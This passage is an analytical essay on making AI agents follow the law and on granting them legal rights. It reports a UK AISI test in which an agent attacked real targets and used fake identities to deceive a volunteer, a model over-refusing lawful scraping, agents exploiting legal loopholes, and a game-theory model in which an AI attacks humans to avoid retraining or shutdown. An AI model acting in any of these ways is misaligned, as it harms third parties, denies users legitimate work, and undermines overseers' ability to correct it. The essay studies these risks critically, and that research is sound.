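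If the landlord insists, the answer is harder. O'Keefe and colleagues would let agents take some legal risks, as lawyers do when they help a client with an arguable position. But a rejected applicant may not get another chance at the flat. A reasonable compromise is for the agent to let the landlord send those rejections himself.

Reporting him to the city would be worse. Suppose 100,000 landlords each give such an agent one instruction, and 1% of the instructions are illegal. If the agents recognise 90% of the illegal instructions but also flag 5% of the legal ones, they will send 900 correct reports and 4,950 false ones. About 85% of the reports would accuse someone who had done nothing wrong, and landlords would soon stop telling their agents anything sensitive. Automatic reports make more sense for a clear threat to someone's life, because waiting could be fatal.

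Suppose the city orders landlords to evict tenants of one religion. Asking the landlord won't help if he means to obey, and reporting him would inform the officials who gave the order. The agent should refuse openly rather than pretend to have sent the eviction letters. Kolt and colleagues agree that a well-designed system wouldn't comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination.

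Extreme laws are easier to handle if the duty only requires an agent to refuse forbidden acts, not to perform every act a government demands. The agent can then decline to evict anyone, much as a human employee can resign. Less extreme laws remain difficult. A tax may be unfair to a minority without the votes to stop it, but an agent that refused to calculate the tax would be substituting its developer's judgment for the legislature's. Kolt and colleagues mention international human rights as a possible limit on the duty, which would at least give agents a public standard.

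### Testing whether models follow rules

*ScrapeBench* (Imperial, Slate and Kolt, 2026) tested six AI agents by asking them to scrape the landing pages of popular websites. Of the 1,895 sites, 1,626 prohibited scraping in their terms of service or in robots.txt, a file that tells automated visitors which pages to avoid. The researchers varied the instructions and counted an agent as compliant if it left alone the content of sites that prohibited scraping. They also gave a similar task to 180 people, who decided whether to press a button to scrape each of 15 sites.

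| Who did the task | Plain request | With links to the site's rules | With the rules' full text and a legal warning | Told to ignore the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Near 0% | 41.5% | 85.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Near 0% | 16.6% | 85.7% | 41.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | Near 0% | 14.2% | 60.6% | 11.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Near 0% | 4.7% | 62.7% | 9.5% |
| Grok 4.2 | 11% | 7.9% | 59.7% | 0.6% |
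| Qwen3 Max | Near 0% | 7.6% | 13.8% | 1.7% |
| People | 48.9% | 57.3% | 65.1% | Not tested |

When GPT-5.2 had the links to a site's rules, it opened robots.txt every time and the terms of service 82.8% of the time, yet it usually scraped the site anyway. Imperial and colleagues examined 1,260 violations, and the agents gave a reason in 535. In about 70% of those 535, the agent decided that robots.txt allowed scraping and disregarded the terms. In another 18.5%, it misread the terms. Most of the prohibited sites (1,024) banned scraping only in their terms, so an agent that relied on robots.txt would often miss the ban.

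Claude's 99.7%, the highest score, overstates how well it followed the rules, because under the same instruction to ignore them it also refused to scrape 98.5% of the 269 sites that had no ban. It seems to have reacted to the wording of the request without checking whether the site prohibited anything. When given the full text of the rules and no warning, it left 83.6% of the prohibited sites alone and wrongly refused only 8.2% of the others.

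People complied more often than agents after a plain request, but they also refused on 38.9% of the sites that had no ban. Their refusals followed the rules only loosely, and Claude, when given the rules, was much better than people at telling which sites had a ban. This suggests that developers could greatly improve compliance by having agents read the relevant rules before acting. Imperial and colleagues think developers may need to do this themselves, because few users will paste a website's terms into a request. But once the terms were in the prompt, most of the agents stopped checking the live site, so a dishonest user could mislead them by pasting in false terms.

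Ignoring a website's terms is much less serious than theft or fraud, and those terms may not bind the visitor, so these results don't show how often agents would commit serious crimes. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) is broader, with 600 categories of harmless-looking requests in six areas of EU law, but it checks single actions, not long tasks. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) found that agents tended to put finishing the task ahead of copyright law. Okamoto and colleagues found that neither benchmark scores nor developers' descriptions of their training predicted which models would comply, so a licensing system would have to test each model directly.

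### The UK test of July 2026

More serious evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026 it was measuring how well seven models could attack a simulated computer network. It had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and left the internet connected. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent went beyond the test and targeted real people or organisations. There were 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 did this in nine of its 43 runs.

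In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a volunteer to accept it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone or forbidden it from doing so. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task seem impossible by legitimate means, but the agent also misbehaved in some runs without that mistake.

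A person who did this would probably have attempted a computer crime, unless they honestly believed the volunteer was fictional. AISI therefore investigated what the model had believed was real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulation, analysed the model's reasoning and asked it what the test covered. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but its grounds for this were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results.

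This is a problem for the fictive approach. A jury could judge whether Joseph Morissette's mistake about the bomb casings was honest. If courts accepted an agent's written reasoning in the same way, an agent that talked itself into believing its victims were imaginary would count as innocent. Courts would be safer asking whether the evidence the agent had justified that belief. Järviniemi and colleagues similarly advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it thinks it is in a simulation.

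The tests show that knowing an act is harmful doesn't reliably stop a model from doing it. They took place in unusual conditions, so they don't measure how often agents would do this for ordinary customers. A written promise to obey the law isn't enough, and AISI (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

### Legal alignment

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems act as people intend or as some set of values requires. Kolt and colleagues, a group that includes O'Keefe, use the term "legal alignment" for research that draws on law to do this. They describe three ways of using it:

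- **Legal rules as limits on behaviour.** An agent building a website would respect copyright, and one writing advertisements would avoid fraud. Law-following AI belongs here.
- **Legal reasoning as a way to interpret instructions.** If a developer tells an agent to "respect privacy" and a user asks it to unmask an anonymous account, the agent could look at similar past cases and at the purpose of the instruction, as a judge would.
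- **Legal institutions as models for design.** An assistant that handles money could follow the rules for human agents, by staying within its authority and disclosing conflicts of interest.

The main advantage of requiring agents to obey the law is that law's authority comes from outside AI companies. Developers now write most of the principles that guide their models, with little public involvement. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of Google's Gemini, which in 2024 produced pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from 1943 because Google had tried to make its images more diverse. Critics could reasonably ask who had chosen diversity as a value for the model. By contrast, people who dislike a law can vote, sue or lobby to change it, and courts can settle what it means.

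The law covers only part of good behaviour. For example, it doesn't stop an agent from flattering a lonely user all day. Kolt and colleagues therefore treat legal compliance as a minimum, and they don't want it to replace developers' liability.

### Too much obedience, and to whom

Legislators write many laws expecting that people will sometimes break them and that the police will not always enforce them. A self-driving car that never exceeded the speed limit might delay a passenger who needed a hospital. Legal exceptions such as the defence of necessity partly address this problem, since a good agent would apply them. O'Keefe and colleagues also don't ask for perfect obedience to every law, and would begin with the central parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law. That is sensible, since an agent trained to avoid every possible violation may refuse lawful work, as Claude did when told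 to ignore websites' rules.

Agents may also obey the wording of a law while defeating its purpose. If a law requires a permit to store more than 1,000 litres of fuel at one address, an agent could split 5,000 litres among five neighbouring addresses. Human lawyers look for loopholes too, but an agent could find more of them and use them in thousands of places before legislators reacted. Developers could make this worse by training agents only to pass published compliance tests. Kolt and colleagues suggest adding tests to find behaviour that the published ones miss, and using agents to find loopholes so that legislators can close them.

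It isn't always clear whose law applies. A salesman in Texas may record a phone call without telling the other person, but California requires everyone on the call to consent. If his agent calls a customer in California, the agent can comply with both laws by asking permission to record. Following the strictest law works here because asking is easy. It would be a bad rule for speech, since a country that bans criticism of its ruler could stop agents everywhere from criticizing him. Kolt and colleagues list the location of the user, developer, server and people affected as possible tests. For the phone call, the location of the people affected is a good test because the consent law protects the customer. For political speech, the user's location is usually better.

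The most serious objection is that in a dictatorship, as O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge, an agent that rigorously follows the law could watch dissidents and report them. In a democracy, law-following agents could protect people from abuse. A would-be dictator needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. Replacing them with agents that obey even illegal orders would remove that check, while law-following agents could preserve some of it. An agent that may refuse to spy on dissidents is safer than one that must carry out every legal command, though a government that controls its agents' training could remove their freedom to refuse.

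Even in a democracy, someone has to interpret the law for AI agents. If they accept whatever reading the president gives them, their duty to refuse illegal orders will mean little. If they follow their own reading, software could overrule an elected government. Obeying the courts is better than either, but a single trial judge could then change the behaviour of every government AI agent at once. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes to panels of judges chosen at random from around the country. Until a panel has ruled, an agent could refuse orders that are clearly illegal and carry out doubtful ones only when a named official has signed them, so that a court can hold that official responsible.

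## Giving agents legal rights of their own

O'Keefe and colleagues describe agents that could have legal duties without being able to own anything. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose starting with rights. They think a capable AI with goals of its own is dangerous if it has nothing to lose, so they would let it make contracts, hold property and sue people who wrongfully harm it, as corporations already can. This is the fullest form of transfer, because the AI would hold the rights for itself and could use them against its developer. The argument doesn't depend on whether an AI is conscious or can suffer, because the rights are meant to keep humans safe.

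### A game that ends in conflict

Salib and Goldstein consider an AI that makes long-term plans, anticipates what people will do, and wants something its developer doesn't. It might escape human control but can't be sure of winning a fight. Under current law, it belongs to the company that built it. If its goals overlap with the company's by 40% and a replacement's would overlap by 80%, the company will want to replace or retrain it, and if the AI resisted, the police would help the company. The AI can foresee this, so it has a reason to act first.

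They reduce the problem to a game in which humans and the AI each decide whether to attack or ignore the other. For humans, attacking includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. For the AI, it means anything that permanently stops people from pursuing their goals. The payoffs are invented units of value:

| | AI attacks | AI ignores humans |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | Humans 1,000, AI 1,000 | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
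| **Humans ignore the AI** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | Humans 3,000, AI 3,000 |

If humans expect the AI to attack, they get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by ignoring it. If they expect the AI to leave them alone, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring it. Humans do better by attacking in both cases, and so does the AI, because its payoffs are the same. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if neither attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

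Threatening to punish the AI doesn't deter it from attacking, because it already expects to be deleted. A peace treaty doesn't deter it either, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce the treaty.

Humans could promise not to delete the AI while still directing most of its work. In Salib and Goldstein's version of that bargain, the AI gets a payoff of 1,500, more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and humans get 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But if a successful attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans couldn't give the AI more than 1,000 and still keep more than 3,000. The promise is also hard to believe, because everything it gives the AI comes out of what humans would otherwise have.

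### How small contracts change the game

Trade can make both sides better off, for example if an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing power. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each side gains 3 if both keep the bargain. Without enforceable contracts, a side that takes without giving gets 5 and leaves the other with 0, so neither performs and each gets 1. If the victim can sue, damages and legal costs leave both sides with 2, which is less than the 3 each gets when both keep the bargain.

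A successful attack gains 5,000 but can happen only once, while the two sides can keep trading and gain 3 each time. After 1,667 trades each side has gained 5,001, so a side that expects to make at least that many trades does better by keeping the peace.

Property rights stop others from confiscating what the AI earns, and the right to sue in tort stops them from threatening to destroy the AI unless it accepts their terms.

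Peace still isn't guaranteed. If each side expects the other to attack, it should attack too, because a payoff of 1,000 is better than nothing. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant the rights early, while humans could still take the AI's work for free. Giving up that advantage would show the AI that humans meant to cooperate.

Some evidence from human conflicts suggests that economic ties can promote peace. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious violence today, though those cities may have been more tolerant to begin with. A randomised experiment, which avoids that problem, found that Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But both studies involved people, who have much more in common with one another than with an AI.

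The model ignores that a gain next year is worth less than a gain today. Salib and Goldstein say that including this would generally mean only that more trades were needed. That is true only if the trades come quickly enough. If each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000. But at a discount of 5% a year, 84 trades a year would be enough, so the objection matters mainly when trades are rare or might suddenly stop.

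A bigger problem is that the payoff for attacking stays at 5,000 however rich the two sides become, even though an AI would have twice as much to seize if trade doubled what humans own.

### What the argument assumes

Like Arbel and colleagues' case for penalising agents directly, this argument works only if the AI has stable goals. If its developer retrains it every few months, the profits from later trades will go to a successor with different goals. The AI's goals must also include something that money can buy.

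Trading must have no known end. If both sides knew which trade would be the last, each would have a reason to attack before the other did. Expecting that, each would have a reason to attack one trade earlier, and so on back to the first trade.

The AI also has to believe that human judges will rule for it against human companies, and that governments won't confiscate what it wins. Salib and Goldstein cite Portugal, where the Inquisition seized the property of wealthy merchants it accused, many of them from families that had converted from Judaism. Foreign merchants became reluctant to trade even with other Portuguese merchants, because they couldn't collect debts from someone in prison.

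Finally, neither side can be much stronger than the other. People can control a weak AI without bargaining, and an overwhelmingly strong one could attack and lose almost nothing. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of everything and each side has an even chance of winning. Each can expect 40% from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each side more than 40%. If the AI's chance of winning rises to 90%, it can expect 72%, and people can keep the peace only by accepting less than 28%.

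Humans must also have something to sell. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour still saves $200 by paying an accountant $300. Similarly, an AI that is better than people at everything might pay them to repair its servers, because its computing power is worth more on other work. This works if the AI is short of computer chips, which people don't need to live. Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI short of energy, which people do need, would do better to seize the power supply and let them starve.

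### Agents that only serve a user

This argument applies poorly to a shopping agent that buys a toaster. If its only goal is to do what its user asked, owning money would give it no interests of its own to protect. It can already make binding contracts, because the law attributes them to the shopper. Letting it own property could make it a worse agent. If it found an $80 toaster for a shopper willing to spend $100, it would have a reason to report a price of $100 and keep the difference.

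Agents sometimes pursue aims that nobody gave them, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. But contract rights would probably not have stopped the agents in that attack, because OpenAI couldn't have sold them details of the scoring without invalidating the test. Many of their runs also ended within days, so they had little future trade to lose.

Salib and Goldstein don't claim that present-day agents need these rights. Writing before that attack, they described existing systems as too weak to compete seriously with people. They would wait until an AI can use the rights for its own benefit. They point out that most states let children cancel their contracts because children make foolish bargains. AI can make foolish bargains too, and an agent that made them with its own money would soon run out. They mention a customer who talked a chatbot into an 80% discount on an £8,000 order.

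### Personhood in separate pieces

Legal personhood is the status of being able to hold rights and duties, and to sue and be sued. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025), by a group mostly from Google DeepMind, describes personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that societies assemble to solve practical problems, rather than something an entity has in full or not at all. For example, an AI could be subject to punishment without being able to vote, or make contracts without anyone deciding whether it is conscious.

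Two of their examples show how different the bundles can be. Under maritime law, a court can seize a ship and sell it to pay for the harm it caused. This mainly helps creditors, who can recover money even when the owner is abroad or hiding behind other companies. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person to recognize the local Māori people's view of it as an ancestor, and that status mainly requires people to look after the river.

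Leibo and colleagues suggest something like the ship's status for an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers, outlives its owner and then harms someone. They argue that requiring every agent to have a named owner wouldn't be enough, because owners die or hide behind anonymous companies. They suggest registering such agents and setting aside money or insurance to pay claims. Roman law had a similar arrangement, the *peculium*, a fund that a slave owner gave a slave to trade with. The owner was liable only up to the value of the fund.

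The comparison with a ship has limits because an agent's software, unlike most ships, might have no resale value, and a copy of the agent could carry on under another name. Leibo and colleagues compare this danger to companies that close to escape their debts and reopen under new names. Registration would help only if banks, shops and AI model suppliers refused to deal with unregistered agents. An owner hiding from creditors also won't volunteer to fund an account to pay them.

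The proposal therefore works best for agents whose owners have died or gone bankrupt. A legislature could deal with such agents more simply by letting a court order the company that hosts the agent to switch it off and pay the agent's remaining money to the people it harmed. The agent would not need a right to sue or to refuse the order.

### Agents as users and makers of law

*Superintelligence and Law* starts from what agents will do in practice, whether or not anyone grants them rights. It describes three roles:

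- **Subjects of law.** An agent that scrapes websites for a start-up either keeps to the sites' terms or breaks them, even if a court can hold only a person responsible.
- **Users of law.** The same agent might buy market data under a contract and want to sue if the seller doesn't deliver. It can't bring a lawsuit in its own name, but online services already let agents hire people to act for them.
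- **Makers and enforcers of law.** In 2023 a Brazilian city passed a law about water meters that ChatGPT had written, and some US judges have used AI to research and draft opinions.

These roles can conflict. An agent that drafts cryptocurrency regulations might make them lenient because it, or other agents, will trade under them. If legislators and judges use agents built on the same model, any bias in that model could affect both the law and its interpretation. Human officials have conflicts of interest too, but a model's bias could have a wider effect than one official's because thousands of offices might use the same model.

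One experiment gives some idea of the laws agents write for themselves. In *Can AI agents make law?*, Ricaud and Galushko (2026) had six families of language models draft constitutions for an imaginary community of AI agents. In each of 40 sessions, one model played several characters who debated and voted. All 40 constitutions banned "digital slavery", and protection from arbitrary termination was among the most common subjects. The models also differed widely, with one devoting half of its clauses to freedom of thought and expression and another only 12%. Protections for humans tended not to appear unless the instructions asked for them.

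The drafts show that the choice of model can change the resulting law a great deal, and that people who use agents to draft laws shouldn't expect them to consider human interests unless told to. The drafts don't show that the models want these rights, because the models were playing assigned roles.

### Who would gain from the rights

A company could use an agent's personhood to avoid paying for harm. Suppose a trading firm makes each of its 100 agents a separate legal person with $10,000, and one of them causes $500,000 of losses. Under attribution, the firm owes the full amount. If only the agent is liable, the victims get $10,000 and can't claim the $990,000 that the other agents hold. Courts sometimes make owners pay the debts of companies they have deliberately underfunded, but the victims would first have to persuade a court to do so. As with legal duties, a statute could avoid the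 problem by keeping the firm liable too.

Developers could also collect most of what their agents earn. An agent needs computing power, and its developer may be the only company able to run it. If the agent earns $100,000 a year and the developer charges it $98,000 for computing, the developer gets nearly all the money while the agent carries the legal risk. The agent could bargain for a lower price only if it could move to another company's computers, which would require the developer to release the model. The developer could also train the agent to have goals that never lead it to ask to leave.

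*Superintelligence and Law* warns that granting rights could also backfire by letting AI agents gain wealth and influence over legislation. Corporations used their legal status to do this, sometimes against the public interest. If agents wrote much of the law, people might eventually be unable to understand it well enough to object.

Salib and Goldstein share some of these worries. They would deny AI systems any right to reproduce or improve themselves and any broad right to privacy. They reach no firm view on whether AI should vote. They would also impose duties in return for the rights, such as keeping records of how an AI uses its computing power and not buying weapons or political influence. Penalties would depend on how far a violation helped the AI escape control, even if the violation had not yet harmed anyone. These penalties would have some force because an AI that owned property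 could lose it.

The right to sue is harder to reconcile with safety. Developers now correct a misbehaving model by retraining it or switching it off, and Salib and Goldstein count both as attacks. If an AI could sue over them, a developer that noticed a dangerous tendency might have to defend correcting it in court. Salib and Goldstein reply that if an AI did something terrifying, people would unite and override its rights. That may be true, but it weakens their case, because the rights prevent conflict only if the AI trusts people to respect them. An AI that had done nothing wrong might fear losing its rights because of what another AI did.

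Their claim that rights would probably reduce the danger also depends on how likely conflict is without rights. Their model treats conflict as almost certain, so rights can hardly make it more likely. In a survey they cite, AI researchers put the chance of a loss of control that leads to human extinction or something similarly bad at about 19% on average, which suggests that many of them don't think catastrophe is nearly certain. In an invented example, rights make a conflict twice as destructive because the AI has had time to grow rich. If rights cut the chance of conflict from 90% to 30%, expected harm falls by a third. If they cut it only from 10% to 8%, expected harm rises by 60%.

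### State laws against AI personhood

At least three US states have ruled out AI personhood in advance. A 2022 Idaho law denies it to artificial intelligence, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". In 2023 North Dakota excluded the same things from its legal definition of a person. Utah's 2024 law forbids government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI, bodies of water, land, plants and animals, among other things. The lists suggest legislators were thinking about cases like the Whanganui River as well as software. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 went further, proposing to stop AI systems from owning property, managing companies or marrying, and to hold the people and companies behind them responsible for harm.

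In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons". More than 150 experts objected in an open letter, and the Commission didn't adopt the proposal.

The state laws block full transfer under state law, but they don't affect attribution, so a shopper in Utah can still make a contract through an agent. They also don't clearly prevent a court from seizing an agent's funds, since courts seize ships and cars without giving them the rights of people. Congress could override these laws in matters of federal law.

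Company law may let software control property and contracts without having any rights of its own. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that someone could set up a limited liability company, write an agreement that hands every decision to software, and then withdraw. The company would be the legal person. A state that wants a human to answer for every agent may therefore have to change its company law too.
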